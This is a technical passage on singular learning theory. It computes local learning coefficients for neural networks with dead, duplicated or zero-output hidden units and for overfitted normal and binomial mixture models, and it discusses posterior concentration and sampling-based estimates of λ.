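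We can check the theorem's value directly. Near this point, W₂W₁ keeps two directions at ordinary size, so W₃W₂W₁ vanishes only if W₃ sends both to zero. This constrains six coordinates to first order. In the third direction, W₂W₁ shrinks signals by a factor proportional to det W₁ · det W₂, and W₃ does not shrink them further. K is therefore within constant factors of six squares plus (det W₁)²(det W₂)², which gives λ = 6/2 + ½ = 7/2 and m = 2.

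Replacing W₂ by diag(1, 0, 1) keeps the ranks of the three matrices at 2, 2 and 1 and their product at zero. But W₂W₁ now has rank 1, so the list (1, 1, 1) becomes possible and λ drops to 3.

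## What do dead, duplicated and zero-output hidden units do to the coefficient?

A nonlinear network has redundant weights when it has more hidden units than the true function needs, just as a linear network does when its layers are wider than the rank of the target requires. A spare unit can leave the output unchanged in several ways. A zero-output unit has outgoing weights of zero, so its activation doesn't affect the output. A dead unit has an activation of zero on every input. Duplicated units have the same incoming weights, so the output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights. These arrangements compute the same function but can have different values of λ and m.

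### One needed unit and one spare unit

The smallest example has one input, one output, no biases and two hidden units with the activation tanh:

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x).

Let the true function be a*·tanh(b*x), with a* and b* nonzero, and suppose the inputs cover an interval around zero. With Gaussian noise, K is proportional to the average squared difference between f and the true function.

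Reversing the signs of both weights of a unit does not affect f, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Swapping the two units does not affect it either. Apart from these symmetries, which preserve λ and m, W₀ consists of three lines:

- a₁ = a*, b₁ = b* and a₂ = 0, with b₂ free. The spare unit has zero output.
- a₁ = a*, b₁ = b* and b₂ = 0, with a₂ free. The spare unit is dead.
- b₁ = b₂ = b* and a₁ + a₂ = a*. The units are duplicates.

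No other solutions exist, because the functions tanh(bx) with different positive b are linearly independent.

We find λ and m by expanding the change in f near each kind of point. Small changes in the needed unit's two weights add multiples of tanh(b*x) and x·tanh′(b*x) to the output. These functions are linearly independent, so each weight contributes ½ to λ, and the needed unit contributes 1 in total.

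Suppose first that the spare unit has zero output because a₂ = 0, and that b₂ is neither 0 nor ±b*. Changing b₂ alone then has no effect, but a small a₂ adds a₂·tanh(b₂x), which is linearly independent of the two functions above. So K grows quadratically in three directions, and λ = 3/2 with m = 1.

If the spare unit is dead and a₂ is not zero, a small b₂ adds a₂b₂x plus smaller terms to the network's output. The function x is also independent of the other two, so again λ = 3/2 and m = 1.

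When a₂ and b₂ are both zero, the spare unit has no first-order effect, because its leading term is a₂b₂x and every later term of its power series is a multiple of a₂b₂. Applying the splitting lemma leaves the residual a₂²b₂², which is the loss of the cross. This residual contributes ½ to λ with multiplicity 2, so λ = 3/2 and m = 2.

For duplicated units, write b₁ = b* + β₁ and b₂ = b* + β₂. The change in f is

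s·tanh(b*x) + p·x·tanh′(b*x) + ½q·x²·tanh″(b*x) + …,

where s = a₁ + a₂ − a*, p = a₁β₁ + a₂β₂ and q = a₁β₁² + a₂β₂². Both s and p change to first order, but one direction remains, in which the two incoming weights move apart while s and p stay at zero. If δ = β₂ − β₁ is the distance between them, then q = a₁a₂δ²/a* in this direction, and all later terms are multiples of a₁a₂δ². K is therefore within constant factors of

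s² + p² + (a₁a₂)²δ⁴.

If neither outgoing weight is zero, λ = ½ + ½ + ¼ = 5/4 and m = 1.

A duplicate can also have zero output, with a₂ = 0 and b₂ = b*. Since a₁ is then close to a*, the residual is within constant factors of a₂²δ⁴. This expression has the same form as the loss w₁²w₂⁴ from the earlier examples, which has coefficient ¼ and multiplicity 1, so λ is again 5/4.

| Spare unit | Weights | Hessian rank | λ | m |
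|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero output | a₂ = 0, b₂ not 0 or ±b* | 3 | 3/2 | 1 |
| Dead | b₂ = 0, a₂ ≠ 0 | 3 | 3/2 | 1 |
| Dead with zero output | a₂ = b₂ = 0 | 2 | 3/2 | 2 |
| Duplicate | b₁ = b₂ = b*, a₁ and a₂ nonzero | 2 | 5/4 | 1 |
| Duplicate with zero output | a₂ = 0, b₂ = b* | 2 | 5/4 | 1 |

Every line has codimension 3, so half the codimension is 3/2 everywhere. The coefficient for duplicated units is lower than this even where W₀ is smooth, because K grows only as δ⁴ when their incoming weights move apart. Kurumadani's formula for nonsingular points also gives 5/4, since two directions contribute 1/2 each and the third contributes 1/4.

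A zero-output unit's incoming weight b₂ can take any value without changing the function. As b₂ decreases from a large value, the local learning coefficient λ stays at 3/2, drops to 5/4 at b*, and returns to 3/2 just below b*. At b₂ = 0, only the multiplicity m changes. Ignoring constants, the drop at b* makes the volume of nearby parameters with loss below ε 100 times larger when ε = 10⁻⁸.

The crossing at b₂ = b* produces no logarithm, because the low-loss range of δ for a given small a₂ is proportional to |a₂|^(−1/2), whose integral down to a₂ = 0 is finite. On the cross, the corresponding range was proportional to 1/|w₁|, whose integral diverges.

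### More inputs and biases

Duplicated units have the smallest λ in this example because each unit has only one incoming weight. With N inputs and one output, the incoming weights of two duplicated units can move apart in N directions. K grows as the fourth power of the distance in every direction, so a duplicate with nonzero outgoing weights adds N/4 to λ. A zero-output unit still adds ½ because only its outgoing weight matters.

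| Spare unit, N inputs | Added to λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| Zero output, incoming weights unlike the needed unit's | 1/2 | 1 |
| Dead, nonzero outgoing weight | N/2 | 1 |
| Dead with zero output | 1/2 | 2 if N = 1, otherwise 1 |
| Duplicate, both outgoing weights nonzero | N/4 | 1 |
| Duplicate with zero output | Smaller of 1/2 and N/4 | 2 if N = 2, otherwise 1 |

In a network with two inputs, duplicated and zero-output units have the same λ. With three or more inputs, a duplicate with nonzero outgoing weights has a higher λ than a zero-output unit.

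Biases have a similar effect. With one input again, a bias c on each hidden unit and a bias d on the output, the network is f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + a₂ tanh(b₂x + c₂). The needed unit and the output bias contribute four first-order directions, which add 2 to λ. A duplicate now has to match both the incoming weight and the bias, so it adds 2/4 = ½. If b₂ = 0, the spare unit's activation is constant but can be nonzero, because the output bias can cancel it. Only b₂ then matters to first order, so this unit adds ½, as does a zero-output unit. So λ = 5/2 at every zero-loss point of this network, and m rises from 1 to 2 where the different kinds of solution cross.

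### The shape of the set with several spare units

In the two-unit network without biases, sign changes and swaps turn the three lines into twelve, which meet at twelve points and form one connected set. Any zero-loss path from a network in which unit 1 has the weights (a*, b*) to one in which unit 2 has them must run along a line of duplicated units.

Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, described the corresponding sets for tanh networks with biases and any number of hidden units. At a zero-loss point, the units fall into groups of three kinds:

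- Units with zero incoming weights. Their activations are constant, and the output bias compensates for their total.
- Units that duplicate one of the needed units, apart from sign. Their outgoing weights, with the appropriate signs, add up to the needed unit's outgoing weight.
- Spare units that have the same incoming weights and bias, apart from sign, and whose outgoing contributions cancel. A single zero-output unit is a cancelling group of one.

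Each way of assigning units to groups gives one simple piece of the set, and W₀ is the union of these pieces. Farrugia-Roberts notes that this work overlaps with two earlier studies. In 2000, Fukumizu and Amari described three ways to add one unit without changing the function: add a constant unit, add a zero-output unit, or split an existing unit in two. In 2021, Şimşek and colleagues extended the analysis to adding several units.

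Two or more units can cancel one another's output only if the network has at least two spare units. Suppose two units in the network without biases share an incoming weight unlike any needed unit's, and their outgoing weights are a and −a, with a ≠ 0. Small changes in the sum of the outgoing weights and in the difference between the incoming weights affect the output to first order, so the pair adds 1 to λ, as two separate zero-output units do. If a is zero, λ stays the same but m rises to 2.

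Without spare units, the set consists of 2^h·h! isolated points for h hidden units, one for each combination of sign changes and reorderings. A single spare unit is enough to connect them all. Farrugia-Roberts proved this by moving other units into a blank unit, whose weights are all zero, in three steps: copying a unit's incoming weight and bias to the blank unit, transferring its outgoing weight, and setting the original unit's incoming weight and bias to zero. Each step follows a straight line along which the function stays the same. If the function needs at most half of the available units, a path of at most seven straight segments connects any two zero-loss points.

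### A budget rule for many spare units

λ is harder to calculate by hand when several spare units lie at the same point, because their contributions can cancel in many ways. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, gives an upper bound on λ for networks with one hidden layer and no biases. The bound applies to any non-polynomial analytic activation that is zero at zero, and to polynomial activations when the true function is zero. Kurumadani also assumes that the functions of the input in the expansion are linearly independent, which holds, for example, when the input density is positive around zero and no two needed units have the same incoming weights up to sign.

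Suppose that R spare units have all their weights equal to zero. With one input and one output, small weights aᵢ and bᵢ add the function

Σ aᵢσ(bᵢx) = c₁g₁x + c₂g₂x² + c₃g₃x³ + …, where g_k = Σ aᵢbᵢ^k

and the c's are the coefficients of the activation's power series. For tanh, only the odd powers appear, so K is small when g₁, g₃, g₅ and so on are all small.

Kurumadani interprets the bound as a shopping problem. For each power k that appears in the series, there are items for sale that cost k each. A network with one input and one output has one item for each such k, and a network with N inputs and M outputs has M items for every monomial of degree k in the inputs. The shopper has a budget of NR, the number of spare incoming weights, and wants MR items, the number of spare outgoing weights. The shopper buys the cheapest items first, can buy fractions of items, and stops when the budget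 runs out or the demand is met. The spare units increase λ by at most half the number of items bought.

A volume calculation shows where this rule comes from. In the scalar case, let the incoming weights all have size about u and lie well apart from one another. They then occupy a volume proportional to u^R. Each g_k is u^k times a linear combination of the outgoing weights, and these combinations are independent for the first R powers in the series. Keeping g_k below t = √ε restricts its combination to a range of about t/u^k, if this is less than 1. Writing u = t^z, we get a low-loss volume proportional to t raised to the power

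Rz + Σ max(0, 1 − kz),

where the sum covers those first R powers. The largest volume comes from the z that makes this exponent smallest. By linear programming duality, the smallest exponent equals the largest number of items that the shopper can buy. Because the calculation counts only part of the low-loss region, it gives an upper bound on λ. Kurumadani's proof obtains the bound by blow-ups.

A single spare tanh unit contributes ½ to the coefficient, as in the two-unit example.

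### Nine spare units or ten

The bound also applies when the spare units copy the incoming weight of a needed unit and have zero outgoing weights. In the scalar case, the relevant powers are then those of the distance from b*. The needed unit's two weights can absorb the terms of degree zero and one, which leaves the powers 2, 3, 4 and so on. For tanh units with incoming weights near zero, the powers are 1, 3, 5 and so on. In both placements, the powers counted can sum to at most R.

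One copy has size 2, so a size limit of 1 allows half an item and the bound is ¼, which agrees with the table for two units. Copies are therefore more degenerate than a unit at zero when R = 1, but the sizes for units near zero start lower and rise twice as fast.

| Spare units R | Added to λ, all at zero | Added to λ, all copying one needed unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
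| 4 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 9 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| 10 | 11/7 | 8/5 |
| 16 | 2 | 13/6 |
| 100 | 5 | 89/14 |

Nine spare units cover exactly three items at either place, because the first three items require 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 units near zero and 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 near b*. A tenth unit covers a seventh of the next item near zero, which requires 7 units, and a fifth of the next item near b*, which requires 5. λ is therefore smaller with the spare units at zero, and that placement is the more degenerate one from ten spare units onwards.

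For both placements, λ grows slowly with the number of spare units. The first k odd numbers add up to k², so R spare units at zero add √R/2 to λ whenever R is a perfect square. In a regular model, each of their 2R weights would add 1/2, for a total of R.

These upper bounds are exact. *Log canonical threshold and singularities in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2010) gives a formula for λ in tanh networks with one input and any number of outputs that yields the same numbers. The formula also covers points where the units split into several groups with different incoming weights, in which case the groups' contributions add. Spreading the spare units over several groups never lowers the smallest attainable λ, because each additional unit in a group at zero, or in a group of copies, adds no more than the previous one did. The smallest coefficient on the whole zero-loss set therefore occurs where the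 spare units are copies if there are at most nine of them, and where they are at zero if there are ten or more.

The coefficient also depends on the copies' outgoing weights. If the needed unit and its copies all have positive outgoing weights, the zero-loss set is smooth there and each copy adds ¼. One or two such copies add no more than copies with zero output, but three add ¾ instead of ⅔, and nine add 9/4 instead of 3/2. Large gaps like these led Kurumadani to look for a bound that applies at singular points.

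The activation function determines whether, and at how many spare units, the bound at zero becomes smaller than the bound for copies of a needed unit. For e^x − 1, every power from 1 upwards appears in the series at zero, and copies have the smaller bound for every R. For the swish function x/(1 + e^(−x)), only the powers 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on appear. With one input and one output, the two bounds for swish are equal at 17 spare units, and the bound at zero is smaller from 18 onwards.

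### Where the bound is not exact

Kurumadani proves that the bound is exact if the linear combinations of outgoing weights stay independent for every nonzero choice of the spare incoming weights. A single spare unit with one input meets this condition. With three spare tanh units at zero, independence requires

b₁b₂b₃(b₁² − b₂²)(b₂² − b₃²)(b₃² − b₁²) ≠ 0,

which fails if any incoming weight is zero or two of them agree up to sign. For scalar inputs, Aoyagi's formula shows that these exceptional weights do not lower λ any further.

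With two or more inputs, the coefficient can be smaller than the rule's bound. Take a linear network, σ(x) = x, with d inputs, d hidden units, d outputs and a target of zero. The rule gives a bound of d²/2. For the 2×2×2 network the bound is therefore 2, but the coefficient at the all-zero point is 3/2. The rule counts the volume where the incoming weight vectors are well separated, but in this network more of the low-loss volume lies where they are nearly parallel.

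The same happens with tanh. For two spare units at zero in a network with two inputs and two outputs, the rule again gives 2, but a general bound in Aoyagi's 2010 paper gives 5/3. To see why, suppose both incoming vectors have length about u and lie within about u³ of a common line. These vectors occupy a volume proportional to u⁶. Along the line, the linear terms of the two units must cancel to within u³. For each output, this restricts one combination of outgoing weights to a range of about u², so the two outputs together contribute a factor of u⁴. All remaining terms in the output have size u³ or less. The total volume is therefore about u¹⁰, which equals ε^(5/3) when u³ = √ε.

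Aoyagi conjectured that these general bounds are exact for any number of inputs. The volume calculation supports only the upper bound.

### Dead ReLU units

A dead tanh unit with a nonzero outgoing weight affects the output as soon as its incoming weight moves away from zero. A ReLU unit, whose activation is max(0, bx + c), can stay dead when its weights change slightly. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1 and c < −|b|, then bx + c is negative on every input and remains negative after any sufficiently small change to b and c. The activation stays zero, so the outgoing weight has no effect either. Since small changes to these three weights don't change K, the unit adds nothing to λ.

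Suppose the true function is a single ReLU unit that switches on at a point x₀ between −1 and 1. Its three parameters determine only x₀ and the slope beyond it, because multiplying the input weight and bias by a positive number and dividing the outgoing weight by the same number leaves the function unchanged. The unit alone has λ = 1, and adding a dead unit doesn't change this. Adding a zero-output unit that switches on at a different point between −1 and 1 raises λ to 3/2, because a small change in that unit's outgoing weight changes the function to first order.

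A spare ReLU unit with b = c = 0 also adds nothing to the coefficient, even if its outgoing weight is not zero. The unit is dead when c < −|b|, which holds in a quarter of all directions from b = c = 0, so the loss stays at zero on a fixed fraction of any small ball around that point.

Aoyagi used this removal rule in the 2025 paper that also treats biases in linear networks. One can delete a unit before calculating λ if its activation is zero for every input and for all nearby weights. In one of the paper's examples, the two inputs are never negative and a hidden unit receives −x₁ − x₂ − 1, which is therefore always negative. For networks with one hidden layer, Aoyagi then divides the remaining units into groups and proves that λ is the sum of the coefficients of linear networks, one for each group, with an additional input for the biases.

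The theorem's proof divides the inputs into regions where the network is linear, but it does not appear to account for the boundaries of these regions moving when the weights change. This matters for duplicated units. Suppose two ReLU units switch on at the same point x₀, with nonzero slopes that add up to the true slope. If we treat x₀ as a fixed boundary and put the units in one group, they form a linear network with two inputs (x and a constant), two hidden units, one output and rank 1. The theorem would then give λ = 1.

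Now let the two switching points move apart by δ. The slopes and switching points can change so that the output stays correct outside a short interval around x₀. The error inside the interval and the interval's length are both proportional to |δ|, so the average squared error is proportional to |δ|³ if the input density is positive near x₀. Two other combinations, the total slope and the output's offset beyond the interval, affect the error to first order. If s and p now stand for these, K is within constant factors of s² + p² + |δ|³, and λ = ½ + ½ + ⅓ = 4/3.

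The function |δ|³ is not analytic at zero, so Hironaka's theorem does not apply directly to this loss. The volume law still holds, because the range of δ with |δ|³ < ε has length proportional to ε^(1/3). For tanh, the corresponding term was δ⁴ and contributed ¼.

The result for dead units also depends on bounded inputs. If x is Gaussian, every unit with b ≠ 0 is active on some inputs. A zero-output unit that is active only far out in the tail therefore adds ½ to λ, even if it is off on every example in a finite training set. But its effect on K is so small that the additional ½ is visible in the volume only at extremely small tolerances.

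## How does the coefficient vary when a mixture model has too many components?

A mixture model treats a population as a blend of several groups, called components. Each component has its own distribution and a weight, which is its share of the population. Statisticians often fit more components than necessary because they don't know the right number in advance. A surplus component can have weight zero, much like a hidden unit with zero output, or it can coincide with another component, much like a duplicated hidden unit.

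Mixtures differ from networks in two ways that matter for λ. Mixture weights can't be negative, so surplus components can't cancel one another. The usual priors on these weights can also diverge or vanish at zero, which can change λ.

### Two normal components fitted to one

Suppose the data come from a standard normal distribution with density φ(x), and we fit

f(x) = (1 − p)φ(x − μ₁) + pφ(x − μ₂),

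where the weight p and the means μ₁ and μ₂ are unknown. Apart from swapping the components, W₀ consists of two pieces:

- Emptied: p = 0 and μ₁ = 0, with μ₂ free. The second component has no weight, so its mean has no effect.
- Merged: μ₁ = μ₂ = 0, with p free between 0 and 1.

Swapping the components gives a second emptied line at p = 1. The merged segment meets each emptied line at a corner, where one component has zero weight and both means are zero.

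Take an emptied point with μ₂ = c, where c is not zero. To first order, small values of μ₁ and p change the density by

μ₁·xφ(x) + p·(φ(x − c) − φ(x)).

These two functions are linearly independent, so K is within constant factors of μ₁² + p², which gives λ = 1 and m = 1. The weight can't be negative, but this only halves the low-loss volume and doesn't change λ or m.

At a merged point, changing the two means has the same first-order effect up to a factor, so we need higher-order terms. Dividing f by φ gives a series whose k-th term is a fixed polynomial in x times the moment

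M_k = (1 − p)μ₁^k + pμ₂^k.

The polynomials are uncorrelated under the standard normal, so K is small exactly when all the moments are small. Let s = M₁ be the average of the two means and δ = μ₂ − μ₁ the distance between them. Then M₂ = s² + p(1 − p)δ², and every higher moment is a combination of s and p(1 − p)δ². K is therefore within constant factors of

s² + p²(1 − p)²δ⁴.

If p is strictly between 0 and 1, this is s² + δ⁴ up to constants, so λ = ½ + ¼ = ¾ and m = 1. At the corner p = δ = 0, the residual is p²δ⁴, which has coefficient ¼ and multiplicity 1, so again λ = ¾ and m = 1. Along the emptied line, λ drops from 1 to ¾ where the empty component's mean reaches zero. It stays at ¾ along the merged segment, including at the corner. All the lines have codimension 2, so half the codimension is 1 on each of them.

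### A prior that diverges or vanishes at zero weight

The usual prior for the weights is the Dirichlet distribution. With two components, its density is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(α−1) for some α > 0. It is uniform when α = 1, diverges at p = 0 when α < 1, and vanishes there when α > 1.

Unlike a smooth positive prior, p^(α−1) does not lie between two positive constants near p = 0 unless α = 1, so we have to measure the low-loss region by its prior probability instead of its volume. The prior probability that p < t is proportional to t^α, so the term p² now contributes α/2 to λ instead of ½. Changing coordinates to v = p^α makes the prior uniform near zero but turns p² into v^(2/α), which gives the same contribution. Choosing α below 1 therefore has the same effect as making the loss flatter in that direction. Since p^(α−1) is generally not analytic, λ no longer has to be rational.

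Now let each component's mean be a vector with d coordinates. At an emptied point, the remaining component's mean must be accurate in d directions, and the weight must be small, so λ = (d + α)/2. At a merged point, the average mean contributes d/2. K grows as the fourth power of the distance between the means in each of d directions, which adds d/4, so λ = 3d/4. The weight there can vary freely away from zero, so α has no effect.

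At the corner, the residual is p²|δ|⁴. By the product rule, this residual contributes the smaller of α/2 and d/4, so the coefficient at the corner equals the smaller of the other two values. Those two values are equal when α = d/2, and the multiplicity m at the corner then rises to 2.

| Zero-loss point | λ in general | d = 1, α = 1 | d = 1, α = ½ | d = 1, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emptied, away from the corner | (d + α)/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.55 |
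| Merged, both weights positive | 3d/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Corner | Smaller of the two | 3/4 | 3/4 (m = 2) | 0.55 |

With a uniform prior on the weight, merged points are more degenerate than emptied points only when d = 1. Both have λ = 3/2 when d = 2. When d = 3, λ is 2 at the emptied points and 9/4 at the merged points.

### Rousseau and Mengersen's theorem

The same threshold, α = d/2, appears in a theorem about where the posterior concentrates. Rousseau and Mengersen (2011), in *Asymptotic behaviour of the posterior distribution in overfitted mixture models*, considered k fitted components when the truth has k₀ < k, with d parameters per component. They assumed that:

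- The posterior concentrates around the true density at a rate of √(log n / n) or faster.
- The component densities are three times differentiable, and each has an invertible Fisher information matrix.
- Certain ratios of densities and derivatives have finite moments, and the true component parameters lie in the interior of their range.
- A second-order expansion around the truth vanishes only when there is no change, which rules out certain coincidences between the components and their first two derivatives.
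- The prior density is positive and continuous in the component parameters. In the weights, it is within constant factors of a product of powers pⱼ^(αⱼ−1).

If every αⱼ is below d/2, the surplus components empty, in the sense that the posterior probability that some k − k₀ components have a total weight below n^(−1/2+η) tends to 1 for any η > 0. If every αⱼ is above d/2, the posterior probability that some k − k₀ components have a total weight below n^(−η) tends to 0 for any η > 0.

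The proof compares the prior probability of two kinds of neighbourhood. Near parameters with emptied components, it scales as n to the power

−½(dk₀ + k₀ − 1 + the sum of the surplus α's).

Near parameters where all the surplus components merge with one true component, d/2 replaces each surplus α in the exponent. For k = 2 and k₀ = 1, the two exponents are (d + α)/2 and 3d/4, as in the table. The theorem effectively shows that posterior mass goes to the stratum with the smaller λ. Rousseau and Mengersen call twice the first exponent an effective dimension, and note that it differs from any parameter count because it depends on the prior.

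Above the threshold, the theorem rules out surplus weights that shrink as a power of n, but not weights that shrink more slowly. The formula for K gives a more specific prediction for two components with known variances. At a fixed weight p, each coordinate of δ has a low-loss range proportional to (p(1 − p))^(−1/2). To leading order, the posterior density of p is therefore proportional to

(p(1 − p))^(α − 1 − d/2),

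which has a finite integral exactly when α > d/2. With a uniform prior and d = 1, this is 1/√(p(1 − p)), up to a constant. The posterior never settles on one weight, and there is about a 13% probability that one of the components has a weight below 1%.

The theorem doesn't cover the tie, α = d/2. Rousseau and Mengersen conjecture in one place that the posterior then has no stable limit, and suggest in another that the extra component may eventually empty. The calculation supports the second suggestion, although the emptying would be very slow. The integral over p diverges logarithmically, with a cutoff at p ≈ n^(−1/2), so each range spanned by a halving of the smaller weight, down to the cutoff, has about the same posterior mass. The probability that the weight exceeds a fixed small level therefore falls only as 1/log n. With 1,000 observations, there are only about four halvings between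 ½ and the cutoff.

The tie matters in practice because Rousseau and Mengersen recommend α = ½ for components with one or two parameters, which equals the threshold when d = 1 and is below it when d = 2.

### Simulations of emptying and merging

To illustrate the theorem, Rousseau and Mengersen fitted two normal components to normal data, with sample sizes from 100 to 5,000 and 10,000 Gibbs sampler steps per fit. With d = 1 and α = 1, the weights stayed unstable even in large samples, while both components moved towards the true one. With bivariate components and α below d/2, one component was effectively empty. With α equal to d/2 (d = 2 and α = 1), the weights behaved differently from one simulated data set to the next.

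In that last case the two parameters of a component were its mean and its variance, so the formula 3d/4 does not follow directly. The second derivative of a normal density with respect to its mean is twice its first derivative with respect to its variance. A difference between the two means can therefore partly cancel a change in the variances. Let a be the difference between the means, b the difference between the variances, and b′ = b + (1 − 2p)a²/3. Once the overall mean and variance match the truth, the third and fourth cumulants leave a residual within constant factors of

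a²b′² + b′⁴ + a⁸.

This contributes ½ to λ with multiplicity 2, so a merged point has λ = 3/2 and m = 2. Here λ equals 3d/4, so the tie is still at α = 1, but m is higher.

A more recent simulation tests both sides of the threshold with the variance known. *A fast non-reversible sampler for Bayesian mixture models* (2025) fits two normal components to 1,000 observations from one, with α = 1 and α = 0.1. Each run started in the opposite arrangement to the one the theorem predicts, with all the observations in one component for α = 1 and a random split for α = 0.1. The new sampler soon moved to the predicted arrangement in both cases. The preference is weak at this sample size. Ignoring constants, the difference in λ favours merged points by a factor of n^0.25 ≈ 5.6 for α = 1, and emptied points by n^0.2 ≈ 4 for α = 0.1.

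The condition on the prior also limits where the theorem applies. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) verifies the conditions on the mixture model for a prior based on the Dirichlet multinomial process, but concludes that the theorem gives no guarantee for the related Pitman–Yor multinomial process.

### Binomial mixtures

In a binomial mixture, each observation counts the successes in N trials, and the success probability depends on the component. Here the true distribution is a single binomial with success probability ½, and the model has two components with success probabilities θ₁ and θ₂ and weights 1 − p and p. Within a component, the probability of each count is a polynomial of degree at most N in the success probability, so the model's distribution depends only on the first N moments of the success probability across components.

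For N ≥ 2, matching the first two moments forces the component probabilities to have mean ½ and variance zero. The zero-loss set therefore has the same emptied and merged pieces as in the normal mixture with d = 1. The local formula for K is also the same, where s is the mean minus ½ and δ = θ₂ − θ₁.

For N = 1, the distribution depends only on the average probability (1 − p)θ₁ + pθ₂, so the zero-loss set is the surface where this average equals ½. This surface includes mixtures of two different probabilities. For example, an equal mixture of 0.2 and 0.8 gives the same distribution as a single probability of ½. Shifting θ₁ and θ₂ together always changes the average to first order, so λ = ½ and m = 1 at every point where both probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1. The prior on the weight p does not affect λ at these points, because the loss does not force p to be small.

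| Zero-loss point, uniform prior on p | K for N ≥ 2, up to constants | λ for N ≥ 2 | λ for N = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0, θ₁ = ½, θ₂ ≠ ½ | s² + p² | 1 | 1/2 |
| θ₁ = θ₂ = ½, 0 < p < 1 | s² + δ⁴ | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| p = 0, θ₁ = θ₂ = ½ | s² + p²δ⁴ | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Average ½, different probabilities, both weights positive | Not a zero-loss point | None | 1/2 |

The coefficient λ at merged points does not depend on whether the weights are free. Kurumadani also studied the case of two trials with both weights fixed at ½, where the merged point is isolated and λ is still ¾.

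*Newton Diagram and Stochastic Complexity in Mixture of Binomial Distributions* (Yamazaki and Watanabe, 2004) uses the higher-dimensional version of the Newton polygon to find the exact asymptotic free energy of binomial mixtures. The result of this method depends on the choice of coordinates, as it did for the parabola. At the corner, the terms s² and p²δ⁴ give λ = ¾. If we use μ₁ = θ₁ − ½ and μ₂ = θ₂ − ½ instead of s and δ, the lowest terms come from (μ₁ + pμ₂)², and the diagram gives only an upper bound of 1 on λ.

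### More components

For k fitted and k₀ true binomial components, Kurumadani derived the upper bound

λ ≤ (3k₀ + k − 2)/4,

from points where all the weights are positive and the surplus components copy one true component. The true components have k₀ probabilities and k₀ − 1 free weights, and each contributes ½. Each of the k − k₀ surplus components adds ¼. For one true component, the bound is ¾ with two fitted components, 1 with three and 5/4 with four.

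Kurumadani shows that the bound is exact if the parameter space excludes the singular points, and that it agrees with known exact values for Poisson mixtures. For a uniform prior on the weights, we can check that including the singular points doesn't lower λ. Suppose component j has weight pⱼ and lies at distance δⱼ from the true component it copies. The weights are never negative, so the contributions pⱼδⱼ² can't cancel, and each must be small for K to be small. By the sum rule, each surplus copy then adds ¼ to λ, whether or not its weight is zero. A surplus component that has zero weight and lies away from the true components adds ½. Copied tanh units could lower λ further because their outgoing weights can have opposite signs.

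The formula requires at least 2k₀ trials. The product of (θ − θᵢ)² over the true success probabilities θᵢ is a polynomial of degree 2k₀ that is zero at those probabilities and positive elsewhere. With at least 2k₀ trials, the distribution of the counts determines the polynomial's weighted average across the mixture's components. This average is zero for the true mixture, so it is also zero for any fitted mixture that gives the same distribution. Every component with positive weight in the fitted mixture must therefore have one of the true probabilities.

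With fewer trials, other mixtures can match the data. With two true components, three fitted ones and N = 3, the model has five parameters but the counts have only three independent probabilities, so the zero-loss set is two-dimensional instead of a collection of lines. Every zero-loss mixture has at least two different success probabilities with positive weight. Changing those two probabilities and shifting weight between them changes the first three moments independently. Hence, as with a single trial, λ is constant across the zero-loss points whose probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. Its value there is 3/2, which is less than the formula's 7/4.

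### Recovering ¾ by sampling

Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, tested a numerical estimator on a two-component normal mixture fitted to data from a single normal distribution. The prior was uniform on the weight and N(0, 4) on each mean. Imai simulated 1,000 data sets at each of five sample sizes n from 50 to 1,000. For each data set, Imai used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to draw parameters from a posterior in which the likelihood is raised to the power 1/log n. The estimate of λ is the variance of the log-likelihood across these draws, divided by (log n)².

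The average estimate fell from 0.835 at n = 50 to 0.764 at n = 1,000, close to the exact value of ¾, which Imai credits to Aoyagi. Individual estimates at n = 1,000 had a standard deviation of 0.139. Averaging over 100 data sets reduced this to 0.013 but left the mean at 0.763, so most of the remaining error is bias. The sampler explored the whole posterior, so the experiment supports ¾ as the smallest λ on the zero-loss set but does not test the value of 1 at emptied points.

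Imai's results for binomial mixtures with 30 trials and 10,000 observations agree less well with the formula. With one true component, the estimates were 0.78, 1.29 and 1.66 for two, three and four fitted components, where the formula gives 3/4, 1 and 5/4. Part of the difference may come from the prior, which was flat on the logit scale, where a probability θ becomes log(θ/(1 − θ)). This scale is unbounded, so the prior has infinite total mass. An emptied component can move arbitrarily far along the scale with almost no effect on the likelihood, which would draw the sampler towards emptied points. If every surplus component were emptied, λ would be 1, 3/2 and 2, and the estimates lie between these values and the formula's.

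## Which points of the set do Bayesian inference and gradient training favour?

In large samples, a Bayesian posterior puts most of its weight near the zero-loss points with the smallest λ. Gradient training moves a single set of weights, and the point where it stops depends on the starting weights and the noise in the steps.

### The ratio of two posterior weights

Let A and B be small neighbourhoods of two zero-loss points. By the scaling law for posterior weight, each has a weight proportional to n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1), so

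weight of A / weight of B ≈ C · n^(λ_B − λ_A) · (log n)^(m_A − m_B).

The factor C depends on the prior, the data and the sizes of the neighbourhoods, but it does not grow or shrink systematically with n. If λis smaller by ¼ at A, the power of n is n^(1/4), which equals 10 at n = 10⁴ and about 32 at n = 10⁶. In the two-unit network without biases, λ differs by ¼ between a duplicated tanh unit (λ = 5/4) and a zero-output unit (λ = 3/2).

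The same comparison works for solutions with different losses. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) write the logarithm of the ratio of posterior weights as n times the difference in loss plus log n times the difference in λ, with an error of order log log n. A fixed difference in loss therefore outweighs the λ term when n is large enough, but the λ term can be larger at smaller n. Ignoring constants, a solution whose λ is lower by 1.5 and whose loss is higher by 0.01 has more posterior weight until n reaches about 1,000. Within the zero-loss set the losses are equal, so only the λ term remains.

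### When λ and m tie

If two points have the same λ and m, the factor C determines which one the posterior favours. We can calculate C on a Morse–Bott manifold if we replace the training loss with the population loss, which makes the posterior proportional to φ(w)·exp(−nK(w)), where φ is the prior.

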